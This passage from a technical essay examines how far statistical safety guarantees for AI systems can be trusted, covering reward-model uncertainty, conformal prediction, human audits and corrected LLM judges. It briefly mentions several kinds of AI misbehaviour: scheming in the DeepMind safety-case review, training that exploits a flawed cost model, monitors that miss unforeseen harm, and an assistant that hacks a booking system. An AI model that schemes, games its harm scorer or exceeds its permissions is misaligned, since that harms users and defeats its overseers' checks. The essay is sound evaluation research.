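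Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, the probability that its safety argument was flawed and disaster followed would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%. They thought it would be too bold to assume a probability that low without a substantive argument, though they stressed that the numbers were illustrative.

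In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the legal scholar Eric Johnson traces how the collider safety argument changed. By his account, physicists gave an assurance in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two teams showed in 2001 that the CERN collider might. CERN then relied on the theory that small black holes evaporate, until a respected physicist questioned it, and in 2008 CERN turned to evidence from dense stars. All five members of its safety group worked in CERN's own theory division. Johnson doesn't conclude that the collider is dangerous. Still, an estimate of P(A) needs evidence of how often such arguments fail, and this series of abandoned arguments provides some.

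### Where would the numbers come from?

Ord and colleagues looked for error rates in similar work. One estimate was that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on getting them right. Nobody has a comparable record for models of intent. The reversals for the do-nothing policy in two of Brown and colleagues' five Atari games make a 10% chance that the model is inadequate look low, though the researchers had chosen that policy as a likely problem.

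The alternative is to ask experts. *Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) describes an experiment in which 12 specialists assessed a nuclear safety function. Three had strong doubts and gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it would fail on fewer than one demand in 100. Yet their answers implied an average failure probability of about one in 100, because they assigned the remaining 10% of their belief to much higher rates.

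Researchers have recently tried to quantify confidence in AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a fragment of an argument about AI-assisted cyberattacks, with seven parts that all had to hold. Developers would need about 99.3% confidence in each part to have 95% confidence in the fragment. The calculation treats the parts as independent, which they are not, and it penalises thoroughness, since every extra step that carries any doubt lowers the total. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, treat probability as one of four perspectives on confidence, alongside logical soundness, challenge by critics and an assessment of the remaining risks.

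Published AI safety cases often don't assess confidence in their main claims. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. They found no assessment of confidence in the main claim, and they declined to give point estimates of their own because the judgements were highly subjective and the evidence overlapped. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a safety case with a target of one in 10,000 and lists the target's lack of a derivation and confidence assessment among the open doubts.

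The second 0.1 is even harder to justify, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to give its counterpart in the collider case. Developers could report a range instead. If the probability of an adequate model is between 0.8 and 0.99, and the probability of harm otherwise is between 0.01 and 0.5, the overall risk is between 0.0011 and 0.10. Tightening the guarantee to one in a million lowers the bottom of that range to 0.0001 but leaves the top at 0.10. Anyone worried about the top of the range would therefore do better to improve the model before tightening the guarantee.

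### Does the argument prove too much?

One objection is that a flawed argument can overstate a risk as easily as understate it. Hanna and colleagues' wrong model of the cliff task, for instance, made their bound too cautious. Ord and colleagues agree in general, but reply that when the stated probability is tiny, almost any other value is higher. This reply is weaker for a stated probability of 0.001 than for one in a billion. But when developers choose a policy because it scores well, the errors are more likely to favour it.

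The formula needs only an average probability that the model is adequate, so uncertainty about the 0.9 need not lead to an infinite regress. If the developers think this probability is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1, the answer is the same as for 0.9, provided the two harm rates stay fixed. The correction matters even if the developers doubt it. Suppose they are 90% sure that it is a mistake and that they should take the guarantee at face value. The risk is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.0109 = 0.0020, still twice the stated figure.

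The average doesn't show how the harm is spread. If the company uses one model for a million customers, there is a 90% chance that about 1,000 of them will be harmed and a 10% chance that about 100,000 will. If each customer instead faced an independent risk of 0.0109, the average would be the same, but the number harmed would almost never come close to 100,000.

Doubt about a model of intent doesn't cancel out in the way that doubt about dropping a pencil does. We can never exclude a flaw in the argument that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. But Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous and the risks cancel. Models of intent have known ways to fail, such as a missing feature or a wrong β. The risk of the alternative still matters. If human dispatchers cause serious harm at a measured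 rate of 0.02, a system with an overall risk of 0.0109 is an improvement.

A second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If each argument has a 10% chance of failing, both fail 1% of the time, and the overall risk falls to 0.0020. CERN's 2008 analysis worked somewhat like this, using three arguments in sequence, with each later one covering cases where the earlier ones failed. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons would not provide independent arguments, because they can share errors.

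### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have a way to proceed without guessing the second 0.1. Suppose an assessor has confidence 1 − x that a system's probability of failure on a randomly chosen demand is at most y, and won't commit to anything more. Bloomfield and colleagues consider every probability distribution that fits this belief and take the most pessimistic. It puts all the confidence at exactly y and all the doubt on certain failure, so

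probability of failure ≤ (1 − x) × y + x

If the delivery guarantee puts the failure probability below y = 0.001, and the doubt about that claim is x = 0.1, the overall risk can only be limited to 0.1009. This follows from Ord and colleagues' formula with the harm under a flawed argument set to 1. The standard is very demanding, because an assessor would need 99.91% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.0001 to claim an overall risk of 0.001.

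A record of working without failure can quickly reduce how much doubt about the model adds to the stated risk. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, calculated the worst case after a run of demands without a failure. In their example, the assessor starts with some confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.0005.

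| Demands without failure | Worst case, 90% initial confidence | Worst case, 99% initial confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1005 | 0.0105 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.00057 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 |

Once a system has handled one demand, it cannot be certain to fail, so the assessor must assign the doubt to lower failure probabilities. Bayes' rule gives that doubt less weight as successes accumulate. The worst case stays at or above 0.0005 unless the assessor also assigns some probability to the system having no faults.

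These results require test demands that represent real use. They also require a perfect oracle, meaning a judge that reports a failure exactly when one occurs, and a model of intent lacks one. If inspectors could recognise every serious harm, 50 trips without one would lower the probability that the delivery company's model is inadequate from 10% to about 0.06%, because an inadequate model would very likely have caused harm by then. If the company instead lets the same learned model judge the trips, and the model misses the extra harms that its own faults cause, a clean record is equally likely whether or not the model is adequate, so the probability stays at 10%.

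Later work relaxes other assumptions. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for successes that come in runs. In the extreme case, where every test repeats the first result, 1,000 successes are no better evidence than one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) studies self-driving cars that move to a new setting. In its numerical example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old setting count as about 120 in the new one.

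Even a worst case depends on what the assessor has assumed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that conservatism is relative, because the most pessimistic prior for one claim need not be the most pessimistic for another. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that cautious use of coarse records can still lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. These records show that a car's safety monitor failed, but not whether it missed a danger or intervened needlessly. Salako and Muhammad assume credible labels for when the monitor should have intervened and do not analyze uncertainty about those labels, which is often the main uncertainty in reward learning.

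### Which conditions are harmless?

Developers can object that every engineering guarantee is conditional. A bridge is safe for a stated load if the steel meets its specification, and engineers don't multiply that load by the probability of bad steel. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) starts from the premise that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, and therefore calls for explicit claims. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines assurance as covering a system only "while operating within its defined scope".

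This is a good defence of conditional statements. Separating the condition from the calculation lets different people check each, and merging them into a single figure, 0.0109, would hide which part is weak. But a conditional guarantee is useful only to someone who can find out whether the condition holds. Its usefulness therefore depends on whether the developers have stated the condition, whether anyone can test it independently, whether its failure would be visible, and whether the certified system itself tends to undermine it.

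| Condition | Stated? | Independent test | Visible sign of failure | Pressure from the certified system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorries on a bridge stay under its weight limit | On a sign | A weighbridge | An overweight reading | None |
| A language model's users send the same mix of prompts | In HC-RLHF's assumptions | Comparison of old and new prompts | A change in the mix | Little, though users may adapt |
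| The delivery customer's β is 1 | In the method's settings | Not possible from the same choices | None in the fit | Search favours policies that benefit from the error |
| A cost model's scores match real harm | Not in HC-RLHF's theorem, which defines harm by the scores | Human judgement of new answers | None in the scores | Training favours harmful answers that get low scores |

The largest difference from ordinary engineering, shown in the last column, is that training can make the condition less likely to hold. Underestimating the weight of lorries doesn't bring heavier lorries onto a bridge, but training moves a language model towards answers whose cost the cost model underestimates. An estimate of 0.9 made before training could therefore be too high afterwards.

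Developers can apply similar pressure. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case observed that it relied on the models lacking certain abilities, many of which the company would be working to give them. They wanted the case to include an explanation of what observed behaviour would invalidate it. Barrett and colleagues propose a separate category, "contextual doubt", for outside conditions that developers don't control. Monitoring after release can help with this doubt, but they point out that a monitor may miss a kind of harm nobody has foreseen.

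A condition that does well on all four counts can reasonably stay in the small print. If a condition does badly, developers should publish the conditional risk, their probability that the condition holds and the harm they expect if it doesn't, with reasons for each. If they can't defend a probability, they can still reduce the harm. Bishop and colleagues recount how assessors of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain could not agree that its protection software would fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000. A review of the whole plant found that a failure rate of one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided separate protection. The delivery company could likewise ban any route whose crash rate exceeds a fixed limit, whatever its model implies about the customer's wishes.

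## How can a guarantee be tested against people rather than against its own model?

The delivery company can measure crash rates without knowing what its customers want. Other parts of its guarantee do depend on what customers want, but developers can reduce their reliance on the model of intent in stages. They can look for signs that the model is wrong, lower the system's confidence in it during use, calibrate predictions on people's answers, or ask people to judge the results directly. Each stage removes only some of the assumptions.

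### Checks inside the model

A posterior predictive check compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. Developers draw a reward function from the posterior, use the choice model to simulate a set of choices, and compute a summary of them. They repeat this many times and check whether the same summary of the real choices looks typical of the simulated ones.

The check should use a summary that the model wasn't fitted to match. A model that can adjust the reward difference freely will always reproduce the customer's 76 safer trips out of 100, so weekly patterns are a better test. If the trips are independent, as the model assumes, the customer will take the same route for a whole five-trip week in about 5 weeks out of 20. A customer who chooses a route each Monday for the whole week would do so in all 20. The check would then expose the false assumption of independence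 that made the limit too narrow.

No summary of these trips can expose a wrong β, however, because the trips determine only the product of β and the reward difference.

Developers can learn how much damage a wrong β would do by simulating people who break the model's assumptions. They know each simulated person's true reward, so they can count how often the limit holds. Suppose they assume β = 1 and compute a 95% limit on the loss from always taking the faster route. Each simulated customer has a true reward difference of 1.15 per trip, but some choose less consistently than β = 1 implies.

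| Real β | How often the 95% limit holds after 100 trips | After 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 88% | 51% |
| 0.8 | 75% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 0% |

A 10% error in β reduces coverage modestly after 100 trips but nearly halves it after 1,000, because the limit converges on the wrong value with more data. Developers should therefore run such tests with as much data as the real system will have.

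The choice of score also matters, because a combined score can hide dangerous errors. When Trinh and colleagues replaced some optimal demonstrations with worse ones, a combined score for correct stopping decisions stayed above 95% until about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. The rate of false stops, the dangerous kind of error, had passed 5% well before that point.

Hong and colleagues simulated biased people and measured errors in the inferred reward rather than in a policy's performance, because in some environments a small difference between two reward functions causes a large difference in performance. A coverage test for a loss limit should therefore use the environment where the system will operate.

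These tests show whether a bound still holds when the model of human intent is wrong in particular ways. But the developers choose which kinds of unexpected behavior to simulate, and real people may differ from the model in a way that nobody thought of.

### Confidence that changes during use

A system can also keep testing its model after release. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, did this for a small drone that flies through a room where someone is walking. The drone's model assumes that the person is heading for a known goal by the most direct route, with Boltzmann-rational deviations. Developers usually fix β in advance. Fisac and colleagues instead treat it as a measure of how well the model currently explains the person, and update it after every observed step:

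new belief in β ∝ old belief in β × P(observed step | position, β)

The last factor is the Boltzmann formula. Suppose a sideways step has a 2% probability if β is high and 12% if β is low. One sideways step then divides the odds on the high value by 6, and three divide them by 216. A low β spreads the predicted positions over more of the room, so the drone keeps further away from the person. The update is fast because about ten candidate values of β are enough. Between steps, the program evens out their probabilities slightly so that old observations count for less.

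The planner rejects any path point where the predicted probability of a collision is over 1%, after allowing for the drone's worst possible deviation from its planned path. It takes the collision risk of a whole path to be the highest probability at any single moment, which understates the total risk. Fisac and colleagues rely on constant replanning to compensate.

They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them against a simulated drone, comparing the adaptive method with a fixed high β and a fixed low one. When people walked straight to the known goal, all three methods were about equally safe. When people stepped around a coffee spill that the drone's model did not include, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance, while the others came closer. The adaptive drone also reached its own goal sooner. When people walked to a goal missing from the model, the three methods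 kept similar distances, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster.

The replayed walkers could not react to the drone, so the experiment didn't test real interaction. Fisac and colleagues also accept that the safety guarantee is only as good as the model behind it. Their method assumes that recent steps indicate how reliable the next prediction will be, but someone who walks predictably and then suddenly turns gives no warning.

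Walking suits this method because a person's next step tests each prediction within a fraction of a second, and anyone can measure the distance between a drone and a person. Preferences are harder to test. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to rewards. A robot arm carries a cup, and its reward can depend on efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. The program infers β together with the weights on these features, and it fixes the length of the weight vector so that values of β can be compared. If every set of weights explains the person's actions only with a low β, the person probably cares about something other than these three features.

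Twelve people demonstrated how to move the cup. When they kept it away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. When they kept it away from their own bodies, which was not a listed feature, confidence was low for all weights.

For corrections, where someone pushes the arm while it moves, Bobu and colleagues use a quicker estimate:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

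Here u is the person's push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the penalty on effort. Someone who twists the cup upright may also lower it slightly. If the robot's only feature is height, most of that effort looks wasted. When a push of strength 1 would have been enough, a push of 3 gives an estimate 38 times lower than a push of 1.1 does. The robot then changes its weights only in proportion to the probability that its features explain the push.

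In a study with 12 other participants, this method brought the robot significantly closer to the desired movement when the correction concerned a feature missing from the robot's list, but made no significant difference when the feature was listed. Participants reported fewer unwanted changes but did not rate the robot as significantly better at doing the task as they wanted. The method stops a robot from learning the wrong thing from a correction, but someone still has to add the missing feature.

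### When a wrong model fits well

Bobu and colleagues also found a case that their method misses. They changed the starting position so that some paths that kept the cup away from the person's body also kept it away from the laptop. From those paths, the program inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. When people took a path that ignored the laptop, its confidence stayed low.

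The customer who dislikes driving past the school creates the same problem as long as the school is on the faster route. The model fits the choices, the posterior predictive check passes, and nothing in the estimated β indicates that anything is wrong. A trip with the school on the safer route would distinguish a dislike of the school from a preference for safety, so developers need variety in their data more than volume.

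A longer feature list makes such accidental fits more likely, because more combinations of weights can explain any single choice. Bobu and colleagues expect that with enough varied input, no single hypothesis will explain everything the person does. Until then, a missing feature can look like slight carelessness. Low confidence also does not always mean that a feature is missing. The formula for keeping the cup near the table required lowering it immediately, but most participants lowered it gradually, so single demonstrations fit poorly even though the feature was on the list. All 12 demonstrations together identified the right weights.

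### Calibrating on people's answers

Conformal prediction removes the model of choice from the guarantee. It takes any predictor, good or bad, and uses new examples to measure how wrong the predictor tends to be. Suppose the delivery app guesses from a hurried message which of ten drop-off points a customer means, and 99 customers have confirmed what they meant. A 90% guarantee takes three steps:

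1. For each of the 99 messages, compute a score that is high if the predictor gave the confirmed place a low probability.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as a threshold.
3. For a new message, list every place whose score is no higher than the threshold.

The list contains the intended place with at least 90% probability. The new customer's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when ranked with the other 99, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The same reasoning held for losses sampled from a reward posterior only if the model of intent was right. Here it requires the 100 cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. A bad predictor produces long lists, but the guarantee still holds. The app can ask the customer whenever the list has more than one entry.

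The guarantee works because customers can confirm which place they meant. Nobody can confirm the exact weight they put on safety, so conformal prediction cannot directly bound a loss that depends on that weight.

Exchangeability can fail even if the users and their questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) calibrated eight small language models on multiple-choice questions with a target coverage of 90%. They then changed only the numerical precision and the temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible answers. For one deployment setting, calibrating under that same setting gave an average coverage of 90.2%, while calibrating under the other eleven settings gave 63.9% on average and 50.8% at worst.

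The effects of the mismatches varied, and some raised coverage. One repair is to list the settings that might occur, calibrate under each, and use the largest threshold. This restores the guarantee for all of those settings, but usually makes the lists of answers longer.

The 90% is also an average over cases, so it can hide poor coverage for some groups. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested this in detecting false statements by language models. As the mix of subpopulations changed, the standard method stayed near its target on average but varied more than an adapted version. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses conformal prediction to put intervals around the ratings given by a language model acting as a judge, and treats changes in the data as an open problem.

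Risk control extends the method from wrong predictions to other measurable losses. Suppose an assistant withholds any answer whose learned harm score is above a cut-off, and people have labelled a calibration set of answers. Learn then Test uses these labels to check each possible cut-off, correcting for the number it tries, and accepts a cut-off only if the labels show, with the stated confidence, that the harm rate is below the limit. This resembles a Seldonian safety test with human labels as the measure of harm. Because the learned score no longer defines harm, a poor score means that the assistant withholds too many good answers or that no cut-off passes.

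*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compares rules that are supposed to break a stated limit in at most 5% of calibration samples. In four of six cases, a rule that relied on the plain estimate broke the limit on new items in 35% to 51% of samples. Rules that added a statistical margin by using an upper bound broke it in at most 3.8% of samples in those cases.

Both methods assume that the calibration labels are right and that later cases resemble the calibration cases. If developers train the assistant further against the harm score, its answers change and they have to calibrate again.

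### Asking people directly

A human audit needs neither a reward model nor a predictor. Developers draw outputs at random from real use and ask people whether each one is harmful. Suppose the raters find no harm in 3,000 outputs. If the true rate is p and the outputs are independent, the probability of such a clean sample is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound U is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

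(1 − U)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.0998%

If the raters find no harmful outputs, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of outputs. If they find one, it rises to about 0.16%.

This confidence bound contains no β, prior or feature list. Even if it holds, a system that gives a million answers a day could give nearly 1,000 harmful ones. Showing that the rate of harmful answers is below one in a million would take about three million clean outputs. A clean sample also doesn't show that any harm exists, and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the matching lower bound is zero in that case.

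Many published tests are too small to support even the 0.1% figure. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that gives harmful outputs 0.1% of the time has a 73% chance of giving none on one well-known set of 313 prompts. If a model gives no harmful outputs on 520 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful outputs is 0.57%. With 2,100 prompts, the largest set reviewed, the bound is 0.14%.

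Setting several limits at once takes more data. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends dividing the allowed error among the limits. If developers want joint 95% confidence that each of 14 categories of harm occurs in fewer than 0.1% of outputs, they need about 5,600 clean outputs, instead of the 2,995 needed for a single category.

The audit also has to sample the right outputs. Auditing answers to ordinary users doesn't show what a determined attacker can obtain, because attackers choose their prompts. If developers audit many versions and release the one with the cleanest record, they need a new sample for that version. The 3,000 answers should come from separate conversations.

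Raters can miss harm, so their labels are an imperfect measurement of it. If raters recognise only half of the harmful outputs, a clean sample that limits the rate of recognisable harm to 0.1% limits the true rate to 0.2%. Only 20% of raters know the slur, so if one randomly chosen rater labels each output, 3,000 clean labels are consistent with the slur appearing in up to 0.5% of outputs. If none of the raters knew it, the audit would set no limit on how often it appears.

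Some harms are not visible to any rater when the output is rated. Medical advice may read well and hurt someone a month later, and a user may be pleased with a reservation without knowing that the assistant hacked the booking system to get it. Developers can plant outputs with known faults to estimate how many the raters miss, or follow up on a sample of cases to see what happened. The estimate assumes that the planted faults resemble real ones, and the follow-up has to last long enough for the harm to appear.

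An audit of harm also doesn't measure whether a policy serves people as well as it could. The delivery company could ask customers after each trip whether they would have preferred the other route, and test its model of intent against their answers. But these would be stated preferences, which can depend on how the question is worded and what customers remember, and can change over time.

### Correcting a model judge

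Human labels are expensive, so developers often use one language model to judge another's outputs. The judge can label 100,000 outputs cheaply, but if it makes systematic errors, adding more labels makes the estimate look more precise without correcting those errors.

Prediction-powered inference uses a small human sample to correct the judge. For an average, such as a harm rate, the estimate is

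average judge score on unlabelled outputs + average of (human label − judge score) on labelled outputs

Suppose the judge flags 2% of 100,000 outputs. On another 1,000, chosen at random, the judge flags 26 and people flag those 26 and 10 more. The second term is then 1%, and the corrected estimate is 3%. The human labels alone would give a higher estimate, 3.6%, because the small sample happened to contain more harm than usual. They would also have a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points either way, compared with 0.6 for the corrected estimate, which is more precise because the judge and the people disagree on only 10 outputs.

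The correction works even with a poor judge, which only makes the estimate less precise, though sometimes less precise than one from human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) adjusts how much weight the judge gets, and its experiments and theory suggest that the result is essentially never worse than using only the human labels.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) sets out the main conditions. The labelled and unlabelled outputs must come from the same population, the judge must not have learned from the labels used to correct it, and the information it needs must be available for every output. Using the same labels to train and correct the judge makes it look more accurate than it is and makes the intervals too narrow. If people are less likely to label the most harmful outputs, for instance because they skip disturbing ones, every method tested in the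 paper is biased, including an analysis of the human labels alone.

Rare harms need particular care. If the judge and the raters agree on all 1,000 labelled outputs, the standard formula adds no margin for judge error, although the judge could still be wrong on up to 0.3% of outputs.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, estimate the judge's two error rates explicitly. If the judge flags a share TPR of the faulty outputs and a share FPR of the good ones, a true failure rate of α corresponds to a flagged rate of

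FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

If a judge flags 80% of faulty outputs and 10% of acceptable ones, it should flag less than 13.5% of all outputs when fewer than 5% are faulty. The test lowers this threshold to allow for uncertainty. With 10,000 judge labels and 1,000 human labels, where 50 of the human labels are for faulty outputs, the threshold is 11.8%.

Their experiments, which included the Safe RLHF data, confirmed that a good enough judge makes the test more likely to pass a safe model than human labels alone. This advantage can disappear when the harm limit is strict. To certify a harm rate below 0.1% with a judge whose false positive rate is 1% and true positive rate is 80%, developers would need about 43,000 human labels to measure the false positive rate precisely enough for a completely harmless model to have an even chance of passing, while a direct audit needs 2,995 labels. The method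 also treats the human label as the truth, so it cannot correct for harms that raters miss.

Developers sometimes skip the correction because the judge usually agrees with people. Arawjo (2026) warns against this in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. In simulations, for many common measures of agreement, raw judge scores were most likely to produce a false finding when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias looks statistically significant. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels before it applies a correction, and Arawjo considers a judge worth using only if the squared correlation between its scores and people's is at least 0.4.

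Corrected judges are already in practical use. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tested this correction on a public benchmark and in a live comparison of two versions of a product. The judge's error rates need to be measured again whenever the system it judges changes, especially if that system is trained to score well with the judge.

### What to report with a guarantee

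Readers can compare guarantees only if they know what each one counts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results in AI developers' reports. An OpenAI report counted repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic report counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. A Gemini report counted a task as a success if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. These numbers can't be used in the same formula, and a reported 0% with no sample size may have been rounded.

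A report should state at least the following, shown here for two of the examples.

| What to state | Delivery limit from a model of intent | Human audit of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity bounded | Loss over 100 trips from always taking the faster route | Share of outputs that raters label harmful |
| What is random | The customer's reward function, given the 100 observed trips | Which 3,000 outputs the auditors draw |
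| Errors the percentage covers | Uncertainty from having only 100 trips | Luck in the draw |
| Model of choice and features | Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, travel time and crash risk only | None, but raters follow written guidelines |
| Sensitivity | Limit of 154 if β = 1, 308 if β = 0.5 | 0.1% if raters catch every harm, 0.2% if they catch half |
| Conditions that void it | An unlisted concern, linked trips, a change in what the customer wants | A new model version, changed settings, a different mix of prompts |

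The sensitivity row should cover the errors that the developers consider plausible and explain why they chose that range. If the system would fail its limit at β = 0.5 and nobody can rule that value out, the 95% figure for β = 1 should appear only with the β = 0.5 result beside it.
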